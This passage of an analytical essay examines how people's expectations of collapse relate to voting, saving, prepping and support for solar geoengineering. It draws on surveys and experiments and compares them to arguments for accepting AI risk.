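A better survey would ask people how likely they think a civilizational catastrophe is without advanced AI, and what chance of an AI catastrophe they would accept to prevent it. To test cause and effect, researchers could first show some respondents evidence that this risk without AI is higher than they thought, and others evidence that it is lower. If the risk affects people's choices as the argument for acceleration assumes, the first group should accept more AI risk.

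Research on public attitudes to catastrophic risks is still at an early stage. ORI's *The End of the World* describes a project, funded by the US National Science Foundation until 2028, that will use national surveys and experiments to study how people respond to human extinction and the catastrophes that might cause it. ORI calls it the first systematic study of the subject.

### Giving up on the future

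Voting is an easy way to influence the future, so people who have given up on the future should be less likely to vote. Avery Goods, a doctoral student in political science, tested this with an online survey of 2,053 Americans in April 2024. She described the results on the blog of the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. The survey measured what she calls an apocalyptic mindset, the belief that America's future is bleak and uncontrollable. The third of respondents who scored highest were about 10% less motivated to vote in that year's presidential election than the others. They also took less part in activities like attending rallies and donating to campaigns. The mindset predicted participation about as strongly as income did, though in the opposite direction.

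These results seem to conflict with Billet and colleagues' finding that people who expect the end soon support extreme action. But Goods's scale includes a question about whether America's problems can be overcome. People who say no are likely to score highly, and they have an obvious reason not to vote. Billet and colleagues measured how soon people expect the end separately from how much control they feel they have over it. Together, the surveys suggest that people withdraw when they think the future is hopeless, but may become more active when they think it is only in danger.

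The type of action could also explain the difference, since attending a rally takes more time and effort than telling a researcher that the government should spend $3 trillion.

An experiment on climate messages, with 59,440 people in 63 countries, found a similar gap between talk and effort. The researchers report in Resilience that gloomy messages were the most effective at getting people to share information on social media. But people who read them were less likely to make an effort for the environment than a neutral comparison group, and their support for climate policies didn't change. Because the researchers controlled who saw which message, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a survey. It is also a reason not to infer too much from alarming posts about AI or collapse, since the people who share them may do nothing else.

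Expecting a short future can also affect how much people save. In a 1990 comparison of twenty industrial countries, the economist Joel Slemrod found that people saved less where more of them thought a world war was likely. Countries differ in many other ways that affect saving, so fear of war may not have been the cause.

Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey (2013), in *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments*, made a fairer comparison by studying families with Huntington's disease, an incurable brain disease that usually appears in middle age. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, so chance alone decides which children will have shorter lives. People who learned that they had the mutation completed less education and job training than people at the same initial risk who learned that they didn't.

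People can cut back on saving or education without despairing. At a hazard of 1% a year, someone has a 74% chance of surviving to spend money saved for thirty years. At 5% a year the chance is only 21%, so it is reasonable to spend more now. Doing so isn't a gamble on a rescue, because it doesn't lower the hazard. The people with the Huntington's mutation had no risky cure available, so their choices about education can't show whether they would have tried one. Unlike people who expect civilization to end, they also knew that the world would continue without them.

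People who expect collapse may invest less in anything that takes decades to pay off. That could include AI safety research, especially if they think another catastrophe will come first. AI could then become more dangerous without anyone deciding that the extra risk was worth taking.

Other people who expect disaster prepare for it privately. Walker (2026) reports in *The internet's latest obsession* that posts predicting collapse were encouraging people to stock up on food, water and generators that autumn. Stocking up is closer to buying insurance than to giving up or gambling, because a person accepts a small, certain cost to limit a possible loss. Prospect theory predicts roughly this kind of caution from people who have accepted that a collapse is coming and want to protect what they will have left.

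Michael Mills, who has studied such preparations for over a decade, told Walker that they are mostly a reaction to general uncertainty rather than to a particular disaster. He also described the movement as historically right-leaning. Its members' fears grew under Presidents Obama and Biden, and subsided for some of them after Trump won in 2016. A change of president may well alter the danger of war or economic crisis, but that danger is unlikely to fall for one party's supporters while rising for the other's. Expectations of collapse that follow elections this closely are a poor measure of background risk and a poor basis for deciding how much AI risk to accept.

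### A risky rescue for the climate

Solar geoengineering is a closer parallel to the gamble on AI. Like AI in Schmidt's argument, it is a technical remedy for a danger that politics has failed to remove. It would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space, most likely with sulphate particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. According to Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger (2019), in *Climate experts' views on geoengineering depend on their beliefs*, it could return temperatures to pre-industrial levels within a decade or two. It would cost tens of billions of dollars a year, which one country could afford alone. But it might damage the ozone layer and change rainfall patterns, and stopping it suddenly would put ecosystems under immense stress.

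The two economists surveyed 723 negotiators and scientists involved in international climate policy. Dannenberg recalls in Springer Nature Research Communities' *The future of geoengineering* that they were surprised to find less support for geoengineering among experts who were more pessimistic about climate damage and current efforts to cut emissions. They found the greater support they had expected only among experts who feared more for their own countries.

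The table shows, in percentage points, how much an expert's chance of supporting geoengineering changed with each fear. The ranges come from analyses that control for different factors.

| Proposal | Experts with an opinion who supported it | Effect of expecting very bad consequences for the world | Effect of expecting very bad consequences for one's own country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include geoengineering in climate negotiations | 45% | 11 to 16 lower | 6 to 11 higher |
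| Invest more in research and development | 53% | 9 to 19 lower | 18 to 25 higher |
| Use it on a large scale in a climate emergency | 64% | 4 to 9 lower | 10 to 11 higher |

The effects on support for research are the clearest, while some of the others are small enough to be due to chance. Support for research was highest among experts who feared for their own country but not as much for the world. The two fears nearly cancel out. If their effects add up, an expert who expected very bad consequences for both the world and their own country was only about one to six points more likely to support research than an expert who expected neither.

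This resembles the earlier case of a government that fears for its own survival and accepts more AI risk than humanity as a whole should. An expert from a country in particular danger has more to gain from a rescue than the average person, and many of the side effects would fall on other countries. If the same pattern holds for AI, a danger to people themselves or to their country will raise their tolerance for AI risk more than a danger everyone shares.

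Among the experts, support for research was 12 to 16 points higher for each step up a four-point scale of confidence in countries' pledges to cut emissions. Schmidt reasons that the world will miss its climate goals anyway and should therefore bet on technology. If the experts had reasoned the same way, those with less confidence in the pledges would probably have been more supportive.

Heninger (2022), in *Against a General Factor of Doom*, was also surprised by the experts' answers. One possible explanation is that some people are pessimistic about everything. They expect both climate change and an attempt to fix it with untested technology to go badly. As in the forecasting tournament, a higher estimate of background risk then comes with a higher estimate of the risk from the fix, and their effects on risk tolerance can cancel out.

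Surveys of the general public suggest the opposite. *Exploring cross-national public support for the use of enhanced weathering* cites some early evidence that people more concerned about climate change are more supportive of climate engineering. *Exposure to climate change information predicts public support for solar geoengineering* (Rosenthal, Irvine and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of about 500 people in Singapore and 500 in the United States, in which people who had come across more information about climate change were more supportive of solar geoengineering.

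The largest survey, reported in *Public perceptions and support of climate intervention technologies* (2024) by Baum, Fritz and colleagues, covers 30,284 people in 30 countries. People in poorer countries were more worried about climate change than people in richer ones, more supportive of solar geoengineering, and more likely to have lived through a major natural disaster in the previous three years (53% compared with 33%). In Peace Magazine's *How People View Geoengineering*, Baum said that supporters are well aware of the technology's problems but think the threat from the climate is even more severe. The argument for accepting AI risk uses the same reasoning.

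But the difference between countries may have little to do with danger. People in the poorer countries averaged 37 years old, compared with 45 in the richer ones. Once Baum and colleagues accounted for a country's average age, it no longer mattered whether the country was rich or poor. People in the poorer countries also had more faith that science and technology could solve climate change. Young people in Billet and colleagues' survey tended to have stronger end-of-world beliefs, so being young may make people both more alarmed and more open to new technology, without either attitude causing the other.

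The public's answers may also change as people learn more. Hardly anyone in the 30 countries knew much about solar geoengineering, and Baum and colleagues warn that some of the opinions could be uninformed. Climate experts are much less enthusiastic about using it. *Expert perceptions of the viability and importance of solar geoengineering* reports that 3% of the experts surveyed in India and the United States supported deploying it and 35% were opposed.

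This result differs sharply from the 64% who would use it in an emergency, although the two surveys asked different experts different questions. Experts answering the emergency question had to assume that disaster was approaching, which makes using it look much better than it does to someone who must first decide whether disaster is coming. People who say they would accept a large AI risk if civilization were collapsing may likewise refuse it when asked about the world as it is.

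Support for geoengineering is still weak evidence about whether people would risk extinction. A government could start by releasing a small amount of particles and watching the effects, and hardly anyone expects even a disastrous attempt to kill everyone. People can also support research without accepting the risk of using the technology, since the research might show that it is too dangerous.

In Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger's survey of experts, about 370 people would have favoured large-scale geoengineering in an emergency, but only about 350 wanted more investment in researching it. Some experts therefore seem to have been willing to use geoengineering without wanting more research first. Some may have feared that research would weaken efforts to cut emissions. But in an emergency, they would be relying on a technology that nobody had properly tested. Someone who dislikes AI but would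 turn to it in a crisis has the same reason to support safety research now.
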